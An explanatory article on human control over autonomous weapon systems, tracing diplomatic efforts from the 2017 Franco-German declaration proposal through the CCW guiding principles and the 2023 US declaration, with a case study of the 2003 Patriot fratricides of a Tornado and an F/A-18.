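# Human control over weapon systems as a general principle and as operational guidance

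## What human control of a weapon means

Human control of a weapon means that people can decide on, limit and stop its use of force. The term is hardly needed for a rifle, because one person picks the target and pulls the trigger. It matters for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human intervention. Most governments say that people must keep control of such weapons, but they disagree about what a designer, commander or operator has to do to keep it. The answer also varies with the weapon and where it is used.

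Control in this sense starts long before the weapon fires. Diplomats use the term "human-machine interaction" for everything people do with a weapon over its life, from design, testing and planning to activation, supervision and shutdown. The engineer who decides what the sensors will react to and the officer who decides where to switch the weapon on both exercise part of this control.

### From activation to strike

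The definition above follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States that discuss the subject in Geneva call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) and characterise them similarly. The definition depends on a weapon's function, so a landmine qualifies whether or not it contains artificial intelligence. A remotely flown drone does not qualify if its crew chooses each target, and neither does a missile that steers itself to a target someone has already picked.

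After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure physical properties of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound. The weapon compares these measurements with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that it treats as a target. When the two match, it applies force without anyone needing to look at the object first.

*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, describes two sensor-fused munitions, the SMArt 155 and the BONUS 155. A commander positions a search area shortly before launch. Once released, the munition searches that area for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first object that matches. The commander intends to hit an armoured vehicle, but a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also have a hot engine.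 The memorandum presents this as a possibility and cites no recorded case, but the possibility follows from the design, because the munition uses heat as a proxy for the intended target.

This is why the user knows the limits within which the weapon may strike but cannot say in advance which object it will hit, or when or where. The profile describes a class of objects, and the weapon strikes whichever member of that class its sensors detect. It can strike anywhere in the search area, at whatever moment such an object comes within range, and that moment depends on drivers who do not know the user's plan.

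People therefore control such a weapon largely by setting its limits well. Control measures are concrete limits or steps that give people control, such as a time limit, a bounded area or an abort function. In a later background paper, Article 36 (2016) argues that a larger area and a longer period of operation always mean less predictability, and so less control, when the environments are equally complex. This condition is needed because a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

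Armed forces already work within limits of this kind. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are a long-standing exception to these limits. The ICRC also sees the limits loosening as militaries use autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more situations.

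### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss these weapons usually sort them by the place of the human in a "loop", loosely the cycle from finding a target to striking it. The most often repeated definitions come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" (quoted in DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026), so a person approves each attack. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts by itself under an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input or interaction after activation. Only the last two fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

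The labels describe a person's position relative to the loop but give little information about what that person knows or can do. Article 36 gave the example of an operator who is in the loop but presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, to show that being in, on or "touching" the loop does not ensure control. Even a better-informed operator may accept the machine's output without adequate checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A veto, too, is useful only if the operator has enough time and information to use it. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this in its own scheme, which counts some supervised weapons as "fully autonomous" because the supervision is so limited.

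*Principles into Practice*, a set of teaching material on military ethics, warns that many people who use the phrase "in the loop" never define it. An officer who places the search area for a sensor-fused munition is in the loop if the loop covers the whole attack, but not if it covers only the choice of vehicle. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* reports a Dutch argument that uses the broader meaning, that people can exercise meaningful control within a "wider loop".

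Ranking weapons by their labels can put the one under less human control first. Suppose a commander fires a sensor-fused munition into an empty valley that scouts have watched all morning. Nobody can recall the munition, but the commander may still have more control over the result than a supervisor who has two seconds to veto a strike on a crowded road.

### What the law asks a person to judge

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Most of the debate is about three of its rules, each of which requires a judgement.

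The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Someone has to judge whether a particular lorry is carrying troops at the time of an attack, or whether a man raising his arms is surrendering.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage, and no formula determines when the harm becomes excessive.

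People who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions in attack to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose the means and method with care, and cancel or suspend the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they expected. Someone has to judge when they know enough to go ahead and when to call off the attack.

The ICRC holds that users of an autonomous weapon must make these judgements when they activate it, assessing every strike it might make across the whole area and period of its use and allowing for foreseeable changes. A warship remains a military objective from one hour to the next, but a requisitioned civilian lorry is one only while the army is using it, and a soldier who is wounded can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds. The ICRC concludes that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict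 the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law already requires human control as such. Article 36 argues that it does, because the legal duties fall on humans, who must apply them to each attack, so a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues instead that the law requires weapons and methods to comply with existing obligations but nowhere explicitly requires human control. In its view, a weapon that passes a legal review meets that requirement.

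How many assessments the user must make depends on what counts as an "attack". If each strike is an attack, each needs its own assessment, but if a six-hour patrol with twenty strikes is one attack, a single decision at the start might cover them all. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that views differ. On that reading, the user must still judge every strike but may do so in advance. Unless the limits on the weapon are tight, this is a weaker requirement than it first appears.

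### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase that campaigners and academics use for adequate control can be traced to 2013. In March of that year, a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told parliament that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) welcomed the pledge and compared it with a 2011 doctrine note from the minister's own department. According to the note, it would be "entirely legal" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its sensors alone, without recourse to a human, if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement. It would be hard for an officer to follow both the pledge and the note.

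Article 36 asked the government to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and set three minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* credits Article 36 with coining the term and records that campaigners and some states adopted it.

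The fullest early account is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats by the political scientist Heather Roff and Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes. The paper derives the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without clarity or awareness, is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

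The premises do not establish how much human control is needed. Roff and Moyes acknowledge this, saying that "meaningful" mainly signals that people still have to define the control they want. Article 36 gave the same reply to critics who called the word vague. Replacing it with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question unanswered.

Roff and Moyes list things that increase human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The list gives designers and commanders something to work on but sets no thresholds. Roff and Moyes concede that it may be hard to specify how much of each is enough, and they regard where to draw the line as a political choice. Others in the same campaign have already drawn it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights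 Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argues that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control over individual attacks.

### Principles, rules, declarations and guidance

A demand for human control can take several forms, and discussions of autonomous weapons often shift between them. The aim of keeping children safe in swimming pools, for example, can also take several forms.

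"A responsible adult must watch over children in the water" is a principle. It states an aim that applies to every pool. A binding rule adds a legal duty and a consequence, such as a law that closes any public pool without a qualified lifeguard on duty. If forty mayors sign a statement that they will keep lifeguards at their pools, that is a political declaration, which voters can hold them to but courts cannot. Operational guidance is the sheet on the wall of the lifeguards' room, with instructions to post one guard at the paddling pool and two when the wave machine is running, change over every thirty minutes, and clear the water if they can't see the bottom. A new guard can follow these instructions, and an inspector can check whether the guard did.

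Whether a rule is legally binding is separate from how detailed it is. The duty to take precautions in attack is law for the states bound by it, but a commander still has to work out what it requires in a particular attack. Similarly, a treaty that demanded human control could be fully binding and still give operators no guidance on how to exercise it. Lord Astor's pledge was a declaration by a single government, and Article 36 complained above all that the doctrine note did not explain how to set target indicators and operating conditions so that, together, they ensured control.

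### How the Geneva convention decides

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and the parties hold a review conference every five years.

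The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal that most of the others support. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" this procedure against progress. Consensus also has an advantage, because any text that is adopted has at least the acquiescence of the states that build the weapons.

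At the review conference of November 2026, the need for consensus affected the wording of the experts' new mandate. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference settled on "develop". The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and will recommend only in 2028 whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a vote of a United Nations General Assembly committee, where no single state has a veto. The ICRC cites this figure in Anews'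 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Drafters who need consensus look for wording that nobody objects to, and "human control" has been easier to agree on than a numerical limit on how long a weapon may operate or how large an area it may cover. The phrase does rule out some weapons. Article 36 doubted in 2013 that any state would defend a weapon that roams freely and kills people without reporting back to an operator. But a munition that searches a field for a few seconds, an air-defence battery whose operator can veto an attack, and a system whose targets an officer approves on a screen could all be described as under human control. What does the general principle settle for each of them, and what does it leave open?

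## The 2017 proposal for a political declaration and the 2019 guiding principles

When the Group of Governmental Experts first met, in November 2017, France and Germany asked it to set out the general principle of human control in a political declaration. They saw this as a first step, to be followed by a code of conduct with politically but not legally binding rules for developing and using autonomous weapons. A committee of technical experts would keep track of the technology.

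### What the declaration would have said

*Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes how the two governments described the proposed declaration to the Group. States would affirm that international law applies in full, that humans answer for the use of lethal weapons, and that humans make the ultimate decision to use lethal force. They would also commit to "sufficient human control" and to developing practical national measures to carry out these promises.

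The proposal partly defined "sufficient" by saying that people would need enough information about the weapon, the environment in which it operates, and how the two interact. The last requirement is the most demanding. A commander who knows what sets off a sensor-fused munition and that a road crosses the search area still has to connect the two facts. France and Germany did not specify how much information would be enough or who would check. They left both questions for a draft that they promised to submit "at an appropriate time".

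They also said that the talks concerned only fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date". France understood these as systems with no human supervision once activated and no place in a chain of command, able to override the rules people had given them and write new ones, and said they would have no military use. A promise to keep control over such weapons is easy to make, because no army wants them and no commander of an existing weapon would have to change anything. The planned commitments referred to lethal weapon systems in general, so a reader could have applied them to weapons already in service, but their sponsors were not asking for that.

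Domestic politics partly explains the modest aim. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, Germany's coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons without human control and called for a worldwide ban. France would not support a full ban, but Germany wanted a common position with France, and both countries could back a declaration.

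### How states received it

Two observers of the 2017 session reported different levels of support for a declaration. Teicher (2017), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, an account for the ICT4Peace Foundation, reports that a "critical mass" of states thought it was time for one. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, which covers one day of the session, reports that most states preferred a legally binding instrument and only a handful supported a declaration. The Group took no vote that could settle the matter. The accounts differ less than they appear to, because a state could want a treaty and still accept a declaration as a step towards it, which was roughly Brazil's position.

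Acheson records that Japan called the Franco-German paper "persuasive and valuable". Italy thought the proposal deserved consideration, and Switzerland supported a declaration in principle, as a pragmatic next step that could include a commitment to a certain level of human control. Cuba had concerns and wanted the session's report to show that there was no consensus. Algeria could not envisage voluntary measures without a binding treaty, and Zambia had reservations about the substance. The United States did not support drafting a declaration at that time. Teicher names the United States and Russia among the states that thought it too early to negotiate a declaration, and under the consensus rule their refusal was enough to block it.

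The proposal met resistance from governments that wanted less and from others that wanted more. General wording could do little to win over either group, because they objected to the kind of text France and Germany proposed and to its timing. Frank Sauer, an academic who attended the 2018 talks, told ECFR that the declaration was a good first step but that some countries might support it to make it the last one.

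By August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile had made a rival proposal to negotiate a treaty ensuring meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. France replied that a treaty was neither realistic nor desirable. Belgium, Bulgaria and Finland backed the Franco-German approach, while Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States considered any concrete measure premature, according to Kayser and Beck. A declaration stayed on the Group's list of options for years without winning agreement. The Group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) still lists a non-binding instrument alongside binding ones and the option of taking no further action.

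### The eleven guiding principles

What the Group did agree on was a list of principles to guide its own work. It settled ten of them in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, and the parties to the convention adopted all eleven that November. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) reprints the full text. In shortened form, the principles are:

- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems, including lethal autonomous ones.
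- (b) Humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
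- (f) States that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain them.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them to uphold the law.
- (i) People who write policy should not anthropomorphise the technology.
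- (j) Neither the talks nor any resulting policy should hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject.

Principle (c), added in 2019, comes closest to specifying what people must do. It allows human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. It makes the "quality and extent" of that interaction depend on several factors, including "the operational context" and the weapon system's "characteristics and capabilities".

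Both factors matter in practice. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles needs closer supervision near a busy airport than in mid-ocean. In the same waters, a munition that nobody can recall needs more care before launch than one that an operator can abort. Under principle (c), a commander should consider such differences, but the principle does not specify how much supervision each situation requires, or whether a crowded setting calls for more supervision or rules the weapon out.

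Article 36 points out that "operational context" could refer to one particular attack or mean only that a system will be used at sea. A state that chose the second reading could decide the form of human involvement just once, when it buys the weapon. Article 36 still found the principle useful because it ties human involvement to legal compliance, but regarded it as a placeholder for more substantial work. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition.

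Principle (c) does not contain the phrase "human control", and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that the omission was deliberate. It says the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected in August 2019 to references to human control, particularly in the new principle. France's position is surprising because a year earlier it had described human control over the ultimate decision to use lethal force as a purpose of its own declaration. "Human-machine interaction" was easier to accept because the term covers any weapon that a person operates, even if only by switching it on.

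France and Germany got a declaration of sorts. Their foreign ministers and those of Canada, Chile, Mexico and dozens of other countries endorsed it at the United Nations on 26 September 2019, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). The Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal grouping of states, sponsored the declaration, which consisted mainly of the same eleven principles under a short introduction. Article 36 remarks that this relabelling allowed the two governments to say that they had kept their promise. The introduction calls for future weapons to be firmly grounded in international law and "state-control", which differs from human control because an army can own a weapon, guard it and order its use while the soldier who activates it has little idea what it will hit. The declaration omits the commitment to sufficient information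 and understanding, which was the most concrete part of the original proposal.

### The American-led declaration of 2023

Six years after it declined to support the Franco-German declaration, the United States led one of its own. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers all military AI, from weapons to software used only in offices. Under its ten measures, senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, and personnel should have enough training to understand a system's capabilities and limits, make "context-informed judgments" about its use and reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

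Some of the declaration's measures are more practical than anything in the eleven principles, which do not mention training or automation bias. But the declaration does not require human control over the use of force. A state could meet all ten measures with a weapon that selects its own targets for a week, as long as the state had reviewed and tested the weapon and trained the crew.

The United States published a political declaration on military AI in February 2023 and a revised version that November. The revision dropped a measure asking states to maintain human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. It also removed "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from American weapons policy, from the measure on the care that personnel should exercise. The February text called on states to adopt and publish their principles for military AI,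 while the November text requires them only to adopt and implement these principles. All three changes made the text easier to sign, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

The declaration is not legally binding. The endorsing states promise to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but the text does not set up a body to examine that information.

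The American text of 2023 was also general, even though it did not need consensus. The United States could write what it liked and invite others to join. The need for consensus is the obvious explanation for the general wording of the eleven principles, but it may not be the only reason such documents are general. Either the wish for many signatures has much the same effect as a veto, or something about declarations keeps them abstract.

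### Does a declaration have to be abstract?

One argument for the second explanation is that a declaration on human control cannot be specific about what people must do, because it has to cover every weapon, from a landmine to a swarm of drones, and remain valid while the technology changes. The other reasons are that the states that sign it disagree about what the law requires and that armed forces keep their procedures secret.

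The claim about coverage is true of the texts that states have written. At the 2017 session the United States argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon system. That is a good reason not to set one time limit for all of them, since ten minutes may be far too long for a munition over a town and pointlessly short for a sea mine. But a statement can cover every weapon and still be precise. For example, "Every weapon must allow its operator to abort an attack" plainly forbids some weapons. It would prohibit the whole class described in the Netherlands' 2017 working definition of autonomous weapons, which Teicher quotes, because no human can stop those systems' attack once it is launched. States may still have good reasons to reject such a requirement.

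States also disagree about the law. In 2017 Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan held that autonomous weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law, while Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland held that the law applies fully to developing and deploying them. A text that declared one side right would lose the other's support. But states can agree on a practice without agreeing on the reason for it. One government may think the law requires an operator to know the limits of a weapon's sensors, and another may think this merely prudent, but both can sign a sentence that requires it. France and Germany relied on this when they said that states could identify shared principles before they had an exact definition of the weapons. Disagreement does, however, explain why particular words disappear, as "human control" did in 2019.

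A detailed text can become outdated as technology changes. Finland told the Group in 2018 that the "trusted space" in which a system operates, such as its time window or geographical area, may grow as the technology develops. A declaration that fixed the limits of 2017 would have become too strict or irrelevant. But human abilities change more slowly than sensors. An operator with two seconds to judge a radar track has as much difficulty now as in the 1980s, so a requirement about the time and information a person needs would last longer than one about processors or cameras. States can also revise a declaration, as the United States did within nine months, and the states that endorsed the US declaration in 2023 have promised to refine their measures and add others.

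Secrecy is the hardest of the four to dismiss. A navy that published the exact conditions under which its missile defences fire would help attackers evade them, and rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may shoot) are often classified for the same reason. But secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the specific values of limits than the kinds of limit a state uses. A government can announce that every mission order for an autonomous weapon must state a maximum duration without disclosing the forty-minute limit in a particular order. Outsiders then know which limit to ask about but cannot verify the answer. The 2023 declaration allows this arrangement, since it calls for development methods to be auditable only by a state's own defence personnel.

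Together, the premises justify leaving the numbers out of a declaration, but not the kinds of limits that commanders must set. A declaration could say, "Before activation, a commander must set a maximum duration, an area and the types of target." This would cover every weapon within the definition, be neutral on the law and apply regardless of technology, without disclosing secrets.

France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) has two parts. The normative part contains principles, including a commitment not to develop or use weapons that operate completely outside human command, and "appropriate/sufficient human control" over the rest. The operational part lists measures to put these principles into practice. During development, engineers test how reliable and predictable the system is. Before deployment, human command defines or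 validates precise parameters, such as the objective, the types of target and the restrictions in time and space. During use, a human must approve any substantial change to those parameters, and operators must be able to deactivate the system "unless technically not feasible".

The outline shows that a diplomatic text can go well beyond the eleven principles without giving any numbers. It also shows how easily the details can weaken such a text. For example, a designer who leaves out a radio link to save weight makes deactivation technically infeasible and therefore falls under the exception.

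### The case for general wording

Peter Asaro defended abstraction more fully in a statement to the Group on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2019), an association of scientists and scholars who want limits on these weapons. He argued that a detailed account of how people control every type of weapon in every context would be far too complex for a treaty, and that states should look for principles that apply regardless of context. He compared this with science, which reduces a complicated world to simple theories that still fit the data. A good abstraction stays firmly tied to the details behind it, and Asaro thought that "human in the loop" failed this test because it was too simple.

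He offered three conditions as an example of a better one. For every attack, a commander or operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to react to changes since the attack was planned. People must take an active mental part in each attack, with enough time to consider the target, the need for the attack and its likely side effects. There must also be a way to suspend or abort every attack quickly.

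These conditions mention no weapon or technology, but they would rule out a good deal. The third would exclude sensor-fused munitions that nobody can recall after release. The first may be too demanding, since few artillery officres have full awareness of a target area several kilometres away, even with ordinary shells. A state could reasonably object to the conditions on that ground, but it could not claim that it doesn't know what they require, as it could with the word "appropriate".

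General wording can also apply to cases that nobody thought to list. Teicher noted that the 2017 session discussed only physical weapons, not autonomous systems that exist purely in cyberspace. A list of controls drawn up there for missiles and drones would have missed those systems, but people could at least have argued about whether a duty to keep human control over the use of force covered them. In 2018, Austria made a similar argument for a treaty, saying that a norm built on human control would be flexible enough to apply to future developments.

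Legal scholars discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges whether the driver was going too fast. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to follow, and the extra work is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

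On this reasoning, weapons used repeatedly in similar situations, such as a ship's last defence against missiles, are good candidates for rules. A standard makes more sense for an unusual mission with a new system, where a rule written in advance would probably fit badly. The theory therefore supports a general declaration only if it has detailed rules beneath it for the common cases.

### What happens when each state fills in the blanks

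Under a political declaration, no court decides whether human control over a weapon was appropriate. The state that used the weapon decides this itself and may never have to publish its reasons. A ban on excessive speed, by contrast, works because someone other than the driver decides what was excessive. Austria warned in 2018 that without a clear international norm, what counts as acceptable would inevitably be a matter of interpretation.

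Governments already interpret principle (c) differently. France (2021) reads it as requiring "sufficient human control" throughout the life of partially autonomous weapons, although France had helped to keep that phrase out of the principle. Under this reading, humans always define the rules of use and the framework of the mission, and make the critical decisions over the use of force. Another government could decide that a legal review and a training course satisfy the same principle. A similar dispute arose at the 2017 session over the Dutch idea of control in a "wider loop". Brazil replied that the wider loop helps to establish who is responsible for an attack, but cannot show whether a weapon is compatible with the law. It said that this requires human control in the inner loop, close to the choice of target.

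Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, examined the same weakness in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She argued that the phrase had won wide support partly because it was imprecise, but that its supporters had not agreed on what it required. She also warned that states might interpret the new standard in ways that undercut existing humanitarian law, and proposed treating that law as a minimum that every interpretation must meet. A state could then not call an indiscriminate attack "controlled" just because an officer had approved it. The proposal would still leave open how much supervision a lawful attack needs, because existing law does not specify this.

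The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2021) made a more political complaint in August 2019, when it told the Group that "constructive ambiguity", the practice of choosing words that each side can read in its own way, might help the talks but postponed any decision about their goal. One remedy is for each government to say what it means. In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) urged Germany to define "human control" before campaigning to outlaw weapons that lack it. Publishing a definition would commit a government to less than a treaty does, and it would at least let others compare the definitions.

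Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that states agree on human control as a principle without being clear about its substance, and that the way they design and use weapons gives it meaning even when governments say nothing. Her main example is air defence. Since the 1960s, designers have automated more of this work to cope with fast, low-flying missiles, and operators have become supervisors who may have only a couple of seconds to authorise or stop an engagement. She cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. An officer in any of these states who wonders what "appropriate" human involvement means can point to the battery's current settings, even if nobody ever decided that those settings gave the crew enough control.

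## Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a long-range air defence system that the US Army has operated since the mid-1980s. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases, trained people were supervising the weapon and had some means of stopping the attack, so the losses show that the power to intervene does not always prevent a mistaken attack.

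### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and software classifies the track as an aircraft or as a particular kind of missile. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, the classification depends on how the object flies, where it came from and whether it keeps to the rules for that airspace. The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen.

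The battery can also send a radio signal to check whether an aircraft is friendly. Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should reply automatically with a code. A valid reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but no reply could mean a missile, an enemy aircraft or a friendly one with broken equipment.

Engineers have to decide how broad each target profile should be, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. If the profile for a missile is too narrow, the software will miss a real missile that flies a little slower or comes in at an unusual angle, but if they widen it too far, friendly aircraft will fit it too.

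In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work with the system, describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works lower in the sky, which is more crowded and where objects are harder to tell apart. When the US Army introduced Patriot, it therefore issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

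In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used Patriot against Iraqi ballistic missiles. These engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct each step, so the crews switched the system to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war confident in Patriot, then staffed it with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

Bode and Watts write that operators had only a few seconds to veto an engagement. According to the British inquiry, the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute. The time depends on the threat's speed and the distance at which the radar detects it, so no single figure applies to every engagement.

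### The loss of the Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

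The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the findings of the British board of inquiry. The board identified eight groups of contributory factors, several of which arose long before the Patriot crew saw the symbol.

Patriot's software used broad criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

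The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the attack. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code common to all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board considered that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

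The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link of its own to battalion headquarters and relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, a term that here refers to the crew's poor connections rather than to the software. A wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

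The crew knew the track's apparent type and course and that it had not answered, but not that the Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. The people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire.

The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. The crew had followed its rules of engagement, which the board judged too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

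### The loss of the F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, American commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare for an engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order started an engagement, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley concludes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

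The missile carried its own seeker and was designed to destroy a target by colliding with it. The seeker found no ballistic missile, and the missile instead hit an F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Register (2004) reports that the aircraft was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain what the missile had hit.

An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged them to do. The new precaution also relied on the director remembering that "ready" would have a different effect in automatic mode. A director who knew this could have used standby to gain time, but otherwise the extra step gave only an impression of control.

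### What a supervisor needs

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists three conditions for supervising an autonomous system. The operator needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for taking back control or switching the system off.

The first Patriot crew could have held its fire, and the second missile could have been aborted in flight. A requirement for an abort function would not have changed either outcome, because nobody recognised in time that there was a reason to use it.

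Situational awareness was poor in both cases. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information about friendly aircraft, while the tactical director in the other case acted on a false track and misunderstood what his own order would do. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Air defence systems did not reliably share tracks, and even a battery's closest link, to its own battalion, was sometimes weak.

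It is harder to assess whether the crew had enough time. A minute is long enough to call another unit if the radio works and the crew has practised doing so, but it is much less useful to people who have learned to fire early and have nobody to give them a fuller picture. The crew also could not wait safely, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery. On 2 April, the order to bring the launchers to ready left no pause for a decision before launch. The Army's inquiry considered the evidence sufficient to abort the missile after launch, but someone would have had to recognise the mistake while the missile was in flight.

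These incidents also suggest a requirement that the ICRC does not list separately among its three conditions. Bode and Watts argue that operators need a working understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and must be able to question its output. Even with a perfect view of the sky, the tactical director might have given the wrong order if he did not know which mode the batteries were in.

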